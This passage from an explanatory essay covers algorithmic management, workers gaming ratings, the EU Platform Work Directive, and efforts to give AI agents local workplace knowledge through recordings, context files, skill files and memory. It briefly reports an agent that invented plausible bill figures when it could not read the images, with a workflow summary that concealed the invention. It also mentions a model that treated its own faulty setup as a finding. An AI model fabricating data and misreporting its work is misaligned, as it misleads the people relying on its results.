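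Workers also organise. Mechanical Turk let clients rate workers but not the reverse, so activists built a separate site, Turkopticon, where workers could rate clients. Through their union, UPS drivers got the company to agree to write tracking into their contracts, not to track them without telling them, and not to discipline them on data alone. Other workers have campaigned publicly against biased algorithms or argued in court that platforms should treat them as employees.

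Kellogg and colleagues call all this *algoactivism*. Not all workers can do it. In the warehouse with the scanners, the software planned routes minute by minute, and workers found it extremely difficult to resist or trick.

The review is good evidence that employers use software in all six ways and that workers often push back, but poor evidence of how common either is, because it draws on published studies, not a sample of workplaces. Its authors say their theory led them to highlight harms to workers, which they thought other researchers had neglected. In discussing bias, they note that the studies seldom show whether an algorithm did worse than the method it replaced.

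### When workers adjust to a rating

The review doesn't test any task inventory or AI benchmark, so using it to criticize them requires a further inference. If a metric changes what workers do, and they then adapt to it or evade it, their work is no longer the work the metric was meant to measure.

If the company ranks its clerks by invoices closed per hour, the clerk dealing with the missing gloves has a reason to do the easy invoices first and leave the gloves problem for somebody else. The software would then record that the clerk works faster and spends very little time on mismatches. A forecaster who relied on that record would underestimate how much of the office's work is sorting out mismatches.

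Ratings on freelance platforms are a reasonable test of the argument because several studies in the review describe how workers dealt with them. Some contractors asked clients to guarantee a high rating as a term of the contract. When a project went badly, they often offered to work for free in exchange for a good rating. Others complained to the platform about low ratings, or opened a new account after getting too many. On one project team, a manager promised to "immediately push the button on your kharma score" if the team finished a milestone.

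Here the metric did change the work, because ratings gave freelancers more reason to take on negotiating and unpaid corrections. The ratings also became less informative. Suppose one contractor satisfies 95% of clients and another satisfies 80%. If the second does free work that wins good ratings from three-quarters of the unhappy clients, and the first does no free work, both end up with good ratings from 95% of their clients. A new client couldn't tell them apart by their ratings, or see that the second had worked unpaid hours to earn them.

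These numbers are invented, and the review gives no figures for how often contractors make such deals. Kellogg and colleagues say the deals partly explain why ratings on these platforms tend to rise gradually. Ratings would also rise if freelancers got better at their jobs, or if those with poor ratings quit.

In response, one marketplace for highly skilled freelancers replaced its star ratings with a system whose workings it kept secret. Such secrecy makes ratings harder to manipulate, but the freelancers could no longer tell what the platform was rating them on or why it rejected some of their designs.

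People sometimes obey a metric when it would be better not to. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes research in a dozen countries in which platform drivers said they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings. Measured by acceptance rate, those rides would count as good performance.

So the further step is sound for metrics that decide people's pay or access to work. It is much weaker for O*NET because a clerk gains nothing by misleading a government survey, though the survey will miss new habits until O*NET next updates that occupation. It hardly affects GDPval or the Remote Labor Index, whose judges look at finished work and ignore the freelancer's star rating. Developers can game those benchmarks by training a model for the test.

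### How common algorithmic management is

Many employers other than platform companies now use these tools. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% said their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan.

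American firms also use more of these tools. The survey covered 15 uses, from drawing up schedules to tracking fatigue, and 76% of American managers said their firms had tools for at least ten, according to the OECD. European firms most often had tools for three to five. In the four European countries, 69% of firms had tools that instruct workers and 67% had tools that monitor them, but only 35% had tools that evaluate them. Across all six countries, 14% of firms had software to penalize poor performance and 23% had software to reward good performance.

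These figures are high partly because the definition is broad. It includes programs that only collect data about workers or draw up the weekly rota, whether or not they use AI. Most firms in the survey therefore manage workers very differently from Uber. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), found that most current tools assist managers and don't fully automate their decisions, though they often make work more intense.

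The survey can't show how widely managers use generative AI, because it groups tools by purpose. One of the 15 uses it lists is monitoring the content or tone of calls and emails, which language models have presumably made easier. EPRS adds that software not designed to manage people can end up doing so. A company's log of what its staff ask a chatbot could become a record of their performance, or material for training an AI system to do their jobs.

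About 60% of managers thought they made better decisions with the tools, but nearly two-thirds of those who used them reported at least one problem. The most common, at 28%, was that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% couldn't follow the software's logic. Opacity therefore affects managers as well as the workers they manage. Nearly 90% said their firm had some safeguard, such as guidelines or consultation with workers, although the survey didn't test whether these work. The trade union body TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* calls the adoption rates alarming and the protections inadequate.

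The OECD surveyed only managers, who might not know how their staff get round a tool. A survey of workers could miss tools they don't know about.

### Managers, bargaining power and benefits to workers

A more recent overview, *Algorithmic Management*, praises the six mechanisms as a framework but criticises how researchers have studied them. Outside the platforms, most field studies have been in warehouses, with a few in factories and shops. These are unusual workplaces. Unlike the clerk's phone calls about the gloves, a warehouse picker's route can be planned to the minute, because the shelves stay where they are.

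The overview also criticizes researchers for focusing on what the software can do and neglecting the people who decide how to use it. Usually the software prompts a human manager, who decides whether to act. Ride-hailing is one of the few cases in which it runs without one. But a human manager doesn't always make much difference. One study of Amazon warehouses concluded that management there "consists of executing decisions based on data analytics".

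Other managers use a good deal of discretion. In one study that Kellogg and colleagues review, managers at a digital marketing agency softened the software's evaluations by working on their relationships with the employees it recorded. This reduced stress and helped people learn.

Workers' bargaining power can also change how a device affects their jobs. *Algorithmic Management* describes research by Krzywdzinski and colleagues on wearable devices that guide people through their tasks. In labour-intensive workplaces where workers had little bargaining power, the devices led to more standardised tasks, fewer decisions for workers and staff cuts. Where workers had strong bargaining power, standardised tasks made the work less intense. These results were short-term, but they suggest that a device's specifications alone are not enough to predict how it will change a job. This fits Suchman's view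 of plans, since a target or a recommended route is another instruction that people have to put into practice.

Some workers are better off with clear rules and a record of their work. Clients on online platforms often discriminated at first against workers from poorer countries, but those workers could eventually overcome this once the platform supplied data on the quality of their work. Such data can help only if clients can still use them to tell good work from bad, so inflated ratings can hurt workers in poorer countries more than most.

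Kellogg and colleagues also compare Mechanical Turk with CloudFactory, which offered similar work. Mechanical Turk workers had to be constantly on call to compete for tasks. CloudFactory's software controlled how much work each person took on, so its workers competed less and could choose their hours more freely.

A Finnish survey found that algorithmic management need not harm employees as long as they know how their employer uses it, according to FEPS, a European think tank. But fewer than half of the respondents were satisfied with what their employer had told them, or felt they could influence decisions about the algorithms.

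### The EU's Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, gives people who work through platforms a right to much of this information. A platform must tell them which data its automated systems use, the main factors in the systems' decisions and how much each factor counts. It must also explain why it has suspended an account or refused payment. These rules protect self-employed people as well as employees.

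The directive bans platforms from processing data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations. Platforms also may not collect data while the person isn't working or looking for work, or try to predict whether someone will join a union.

The directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close an account. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a survey of platform workers in Texas in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those later turned out to have done nothing wrong. A manager who approves whatever the software recommends wouldn't prevent many of these mistakes. The directive therefore also requires platforms to train the people who oversee automated decisions, give them the authority to overrule those decisions, and protect them from dismissal for doing so.

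It also covers who is an employee. If the facts, including any use of automated monitoring, show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law will presume that the platform employs them unless the platform proves otherwise. Drivers whom a company doesn't call employees can now use the software that manages them as evidence that they are.

More openness may bring back some of the gaming that platforms tried to stop by keeping their formulas secret. A driver who knows exactly how much the acceptance rate counts can take just enough rides to avoid a penalty. That tradeoff may be worthwhile, since the driver could also turn down an unsafe ride without having to guess the consequences.

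The directive covers only platforms, so it does not apply to a clerk in an ordinary accounts office whose employer counts invoices. According to the OECD, the president of the European Commission has called for an initiative on algorithmic management, and Europeans are debating whether they need further laws.

Even for platform workers, much depends on national governments, which had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into their own law. Stawiska (2026) reported the next day, in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, that all but four of the 27 had missed the deadline. Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had passed their laws by the start of the month, and Lithuania appears to be the fourth, judging by Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Eight countries, including Germany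 and Denmark, hadn't published a draft, according to Simet and Bacciarelli.

In Germany, part of the debate is about food couriers who work for subcontractors instead of the platform. The directive requires that they have the same protection as people the platform hires directly. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, has suggested requiring platforms to employ couriers directly, and *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports a ban on subcontracting.

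## Whether local practice can be recorded for AI

An obvious reply to Suchman is that if procedures and task lists leave out what people in a particular office know, the employer can collect that knowledge and give it to the AI system. Many employers now hold detailed records of their staff at work. Somebody could write down what the clerk knows, such as that one supplier ships in two lots, or a program could find it in the clerk's old emails.

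Suchman called filling the gaps in procedures "an endless task". But an incomplete description is still useful to an employer if the AI does better with it than without it, and researchers can test whether it does.

### Learning from skilled workers

The best-known test took place in customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 people who gave customers technical help by chat. An AI assistant suggested what to write during chats. People got the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. The assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average.

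In the 2023 version of the study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found an average gain of 14%. The gain was 34% for novice and low-skilled workers, with minimal effect on experienced and highly skilled workers. They also found suggestive evidence that the assistant was spreading the practices of the more able workers to everyone else.

Learning from chats avoids two problems with written procedures. The logs record what workers wrote to customers, even where it differed from the manual. The skilled workers also didn't have to explain what made their replies good, so it didn't matter if they couldn't put everything they knew into words.

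Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gains were largest for moderately rare problems. Workers had less experience with these, but the AI still had enough examples to learn from. That explanation suggests the assistant would help less with a problem that almost nobody had seen before.

Customer support by chat also suits this method unusually well, because most of the work is in the conversation and the software keeps all of it. An accounts office records much less of its work. In the case of the gloves, a program could learn from the clerk's email to the buyer, but nobody recorded the call to the warehouse or the call in which the buyer agreed to the new price. The support workers could ignore a bad suggestion, so the study doesn't show how the AI would have done by itself.

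The most skilled workers saw small declines in the quality of their work. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, also found signs that AI can disrupt the way top performers work. If the best people start following suggestions based on their own old conversations, the company will have fewer new practices to learn from.

### Inferring workflows from screen recordings

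Some researchers record workers' screens, because most office work doesn't happen in a chat. For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) hired 48 freelancers, three for each of 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. A program logged every key press and mouse action and took a screenshot each time. The average recording had 5,831 actions, or 981 after the researchers merged repeated key presses and scrolls.

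A list of 981 clicks is hard to learn from, so the next job was to turn it into a *workflow*, a series of steps that each have a purpose. The program first compared each screenshot with the one before. A large change, such as a switch from a web browser to a code editor, probably meant a new step. But zooming in on a page also changes the whole picture, so this method produced too many steps. An AI model then merged neighbouring steps that had the same purpose, such as combining widening a column, making the header bold and adding borders into "apply formatting to data sheet". Finally, it grouped small steps into larger ones and wrote a goal for each.

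A second check used the same AI model to judge whether each goal matched the recorded actions. The model found a match for 92.8% of the steps in the human workflows and 95.6% of those in workflows inferred from AI agents. People who checked these judgments agreed with them reasonably well (a kappa of 0.64).

Wang and colleagues then compared how people and agents did the same tasks. 83% of the steps matched, almost always in the same order. The steps differed more in detail, because the agents wrote programs for nearly everything, including slides and logos, while people mostly used ordinary software such as Excel and PowerPoint. The agents were much faster, but their success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'.

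So did it help to give an agent a recording of how a person had done the job? Wang and colleagues describe two attempts:

- **Bills.** An agent had to copy figures from pictures of bills into a spreadsheet. It couldn't read them, so it made up plausible numbers. When the researchers gave it the human workflow, it looked at the bills one at a time, took the figures from each, combined them at the end, and got the task right.
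- **Finding files.** Another agent failed a data analysis task because it couldn't get through the folders to the files it needed. The human workflow didn't help. The researchers think the agent already knew the steps and just couldn't carry them out. When a person fetched the files, it finished the analysis correctly, and the job took 68.7% less time than a person needed alone.

These are demonstrations on single tasks with agents from 2025, so they can't show how often a recording helps. The agents failed for two different reasons, and a better description of the work fixed only one of them.

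When an agent made something up, the workflow inferred from the recording also often just repeated the user's instruction. One step read "create a Python script to extract data from 5 receipts just viewed", but the agent had invented five entries and exported them to Excel. Suchman distrusted accounts of work that mirror the instructions in this way. The agents' workflows had scored 95.6% on the check for accuracy, yet this one did not show that the entries were invented.

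Recordings of people working can also be incomplete. Wang and colleagues noticed that skilled workers often opened a file halfway through a task to check it, and went back to reread the instructions. A recording shows that someone opened the file, but not what made them suspect a problem.

### Context files and skill files

A simpler approach is to write the local knowledge down for the agent. Programmers already do this with *context files*, which an agent reads at the start of every job on a project. A typical file has an overview of the code, the commands for running tests and the project's style rules. More than 60,000 public software projects had one by the time *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they work.

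The researchers collected 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose programmers had written context files. Four AI models tried each task without a context file, with the programmers' file, and with an AI-written one. The models also tried 300 tasks from better-known projects that had no context files, both with and without an AI-written one.

*Skill files* are a more selective version of the same idea. Each covers one kind of task. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) explains that an agent first loads only a short description of each skill and when to use it, about 100 tokens (words or parts of words) per skill. If a description fits the job, the agent loads the full instructions, and it opens further documents only when it needs them. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested skill files on 87 tasks with 18 combinations of AI model and agent software. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research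 on agent skills, discusses an earlier release of the same test.

| What the agent got | Average change in success |
|---|---|
| Context file written by programmers | +2.4% |
| Context file written by AI, lesser-known projects | −2% |
| Context file written by AI, better-known projects | −0.5% |
| Skill files chosen for the task | +16.6 percentage points |
| Skill files of moderate length (earlier release) | +18.8 percentage points |
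| Skill files with exhaustive documentation (earlier release) | −2.9 percentage points |

None of the three context-file results was statistically significant. If the programmers' files made no difference, a gap as large as 2.4% would still turn up about one time in five. But the programmers' files did significantly better than the AI-written ones.

The agents did follow the files. When a context file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python software, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't. They also ran more tests and read more of the code. This extra work raised the cost by about 20% without solving more problems. The overviews, which AI companies recommend, didn't help agents find the right part of the code faster. One model kept searching for the context file and rereading it, although the software had already given it the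 text.

If the cost per task rises by 20%, an agent that solves half its tasks would have to solve 60% of them to keep the cost per solved task the same. But the increase is small in dollars: for one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the programmers' files raised the cost from $1.15 to $1.30 per task. Saving a programmer even a minute of corrections would be worth more than those 15 cents.

The test probably also put context files at a disadvantage in two ways. Many of the problem reports were too vague, so the researchers had an AI rewrite them with precise specifications. That was necessary for a fair test of the code, but it supplied some of the context that a file might otherwise have provided. The score also depended on automated tests, whereas many context files contain style rules and conventions. METR's maintainers rejected working changes for ignoring such conventions, so a file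 could make a change more acceptable to them without affecting this score. Gloaguen and colleagues accept that the files are useful for unusual practices, and recommend leaving out anything the project's documentation already covers.

Skill files did much better on average, but the gain ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 points depending on the model and software. In the earlier release, the success rate fell on 16 of 84 tasks, by 39.3 points in the worst case. *SoK* attributes the worst losses to skill files that added conflicting advice on tasks the model already did well. *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026) describes a similar result from another test, SWE-Skills-Bench, in which many skills hardly helped with software engineering and some did harm because they contradicted the project's context.

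The results for these two kinds of file aren't directly comparable because the tasks were different. Still, it makes sense that instructions for the job at hand would help more than a general introduction to the project. The people who ran the skill tests had also chosen suitable files beforehand. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that an agent at work has to choose from whatever files are installed. An accounts office might have one file for late deliveries and another for price changes, and the gloves invoice needs both. *SkillBuffBench* compares agents that have no skill file, a hand-picked one, or a library to choose from.

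### Agent memory

Somebody has to write and update a context file. Agents with *memory* can do some of this themselves by saving notes during one job and reading them in the next. After paying for the gloves, an agent might note that this supplier ships in two lots and that the warehouse sometimes logs the second lot late. The next time a delivery looked short, the agent could ask about a second lot before disputing the invoice.

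Notes like these are closer than a manual to how people learn a job, because they come from real cases in that office. Xerox's database of repair tips worked in much the same way, but the technicians who wrote the tips could recognise one worth sharing. An AI could record a mistake as if it were a useful lesson. GPT-6 Astra mistook its own faulty setup for a finding about other models, and if it had been keeping notes like these, it might have saved that finding and relied on it later.

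The agents in the table's skill-file results began each task without memory, so those results can't show how much memory helps. *SkillBuffBench* is designed to measure this by running the same agents with memory switched on and off. So far it covers research tasks in biology and materials science.

### Notes that go out of date

A note that the supplier sends orders in two shipments is helpful until the supplier changes warehouses. After that, the agent may hold back a justified complaint while it waits for a second delivery that isn't coming. Xerox's repair manual also went out of date when engineers changed the copier.

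*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends reviewing context files regularly, as people do with a program's settings, and testing whether each file is still useful enough to keep. A short command can be worth keeping if it stops an agent from repeatedly trying the wrong thing, while a long file that nobody checks may not be.

That is sensible advice, but following it creates more work for someone in the office. An agent could do part of that work by comparing its notes with recent deliveries. It would have more trouble noticing a change that leaves no trace in the records, such as a new buyer who prefers a phone call to an email.

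### Reorganising work so that computers can record it

Employers can also change the work to make it easier to record. Philip Agre called this *capture* in his 1994 paper *Surveillance and capture*, and contrasted it with the more familiar idea of surveillance. People who worry about surveillance picture Big Brother watching them. Capture comes from ordinary software design, in which people reorganise an activity so that computers can track it as it happens.

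Agre (2001), in *Changing Places*, divides the process into five stages, and uses a library as one of the examples:

1. **Analysis.** A designer reduces the activity to basic things and actions, such as readers, books, borrowing and returning.
2. **Articulation.** The designer works out a "grammar", a set of rules for which sequences of actions are allowed.
3. **Imposition.** The library gets people to follow the rules, for example by installing a theft detector and putting a guard near the door.
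4. **Instrumentation.** Staff put barcodes on the books and scan them at each loan.
5. **Elaboration.** The library now has records that it can use for other purposes, good or bad, including judging the staff.

In a passage that Carrigan (2023) quotes in *How platforms shape the parameters of agency*, Agre writes that people using such a system can combine the permitted actions in endless ways. But they can't record an action that the grammar doesn't include. The print operators had this problem when they shared a job.

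Agre thought designers faced a tradeoff, because a system can do more if people give it more structured information, but collecting this information takes work. His example was software for recording why engineers made each design decision. If it required them to break their reasons into very small pieces, it could slow down the design itself.

One way to avoid this was to let the computer guess. Agre describes an information display that used a camera to see which topics passers-by glanced at, and assumed those topics interested them. Nobody had to press a button, and a wrong guess did no harm. But he expected guessing to fail once the results mattered. A computer that tried to guess when the small talk had ended and the meeting had started would probably annoy people.

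Current AI has made it far more practical to guess what people are doing. A model with a transcript could probably tell small talk from the start of a meeting, and Wang and colleagues inferred workflows without asking their freelancers to label anything. So an employer can now get a fairly detailed account of some work without forcing people to do it in a fixed way. This removes much of the burden that Agre described, but his worry about mistakes still applies, since the program that labelled invented receipts as extracted data was also guessing.

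### Who gains when work is recorded

Suchman (2016), in *Making work visible*, a reprint of a 1995 article, argues that every description of work is an interpretation that serves particular interests, so it matters who makes it and why. According to AcaWiki's summary of the article, also titled *Making work visible*, lawyers at one firm had a naive picture of one of their paralegals' tasks, which was complicated and required a good deal of interpretation. Suchman thought such mistakes were easier to make at a distance from the work. A lawyer who relied on that picture could easily conclude that a machine or a lower-paid worker could do the task.

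A more accurate description of their work might have helped the paralegals get credit for their skill. But such a description can also give managers more control. Airline ground staff tracked planes to coordinate with one another, and management used the records to evaluate the staff. The staff needed some leeway between the schedule and what it took to get a plane off the ground, and closer tracking can reduce that leeway.

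The same question arises with AI. In the customer-support study, skilled workers' methods made beginners more productive, but the skilled workers gained little. Their employer could have paid them for their contribution, as a publisher pays an author. Without such payment, workers who expect to lose their jobs or their advantage over colleagues have a good reason not to share what they know.

Meta met this kind of resistance after announcing the Model Capability Initiative in April 2026, a tool that would log employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train its AI models. The company argued that agents need "real examples of how people actually use" computers, and said it would use the data for nothing else (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). More than 1,500 people signed a workers' petition against the programme.

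By early June, Meta was letting staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. They could also ask for a permanent exemption, though Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought the company was unlikely to grant every request. Later that month, Meta said it would pause the whole programme while it investigated security concerns (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees*). The company gave no date for restarting it.

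The pauses were a reasonable concession, but they also affect what an AI system can learn from the data. People are likely to switch off recording for private messages, and perhaps for awkward negotiations or work they aren't sure about. Those may be the hardest parts of the job to learn from other sources. Workers can also leave the recorder on and avoid being recorded by moving a conversation to the corridor.

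### Gaps that better data closed

In these tests, recordings and written instructions supplied information that ordinary descriptions of work leave out. Support workers got advice based on what skilled colleagues had done with similar problems. One agent learned to read bills one at a time, and others began using a project's preferred tools because a file mentioned them. AI can therefore have this kind of knowledge even if it is local or nobody had put it in a manual.

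Other failures remained even when the agent had the information. It could know the steps but fail to reach the files, or follow a project's instructions carefully without solving more problems. Advice that was good in general sometimes made results worse in a particular project. In such cases the agent needed more skill, or better judgment about which advice to use, and a longer instruction file could easily have made the results worse.

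Recordings also can't include anything that happens after they are made, such as this morning's delivery of gloves. But a file could note that the clerk rings the warehouse when this supplier's delivery looks short, so an agent using it would at least know whom to ask.
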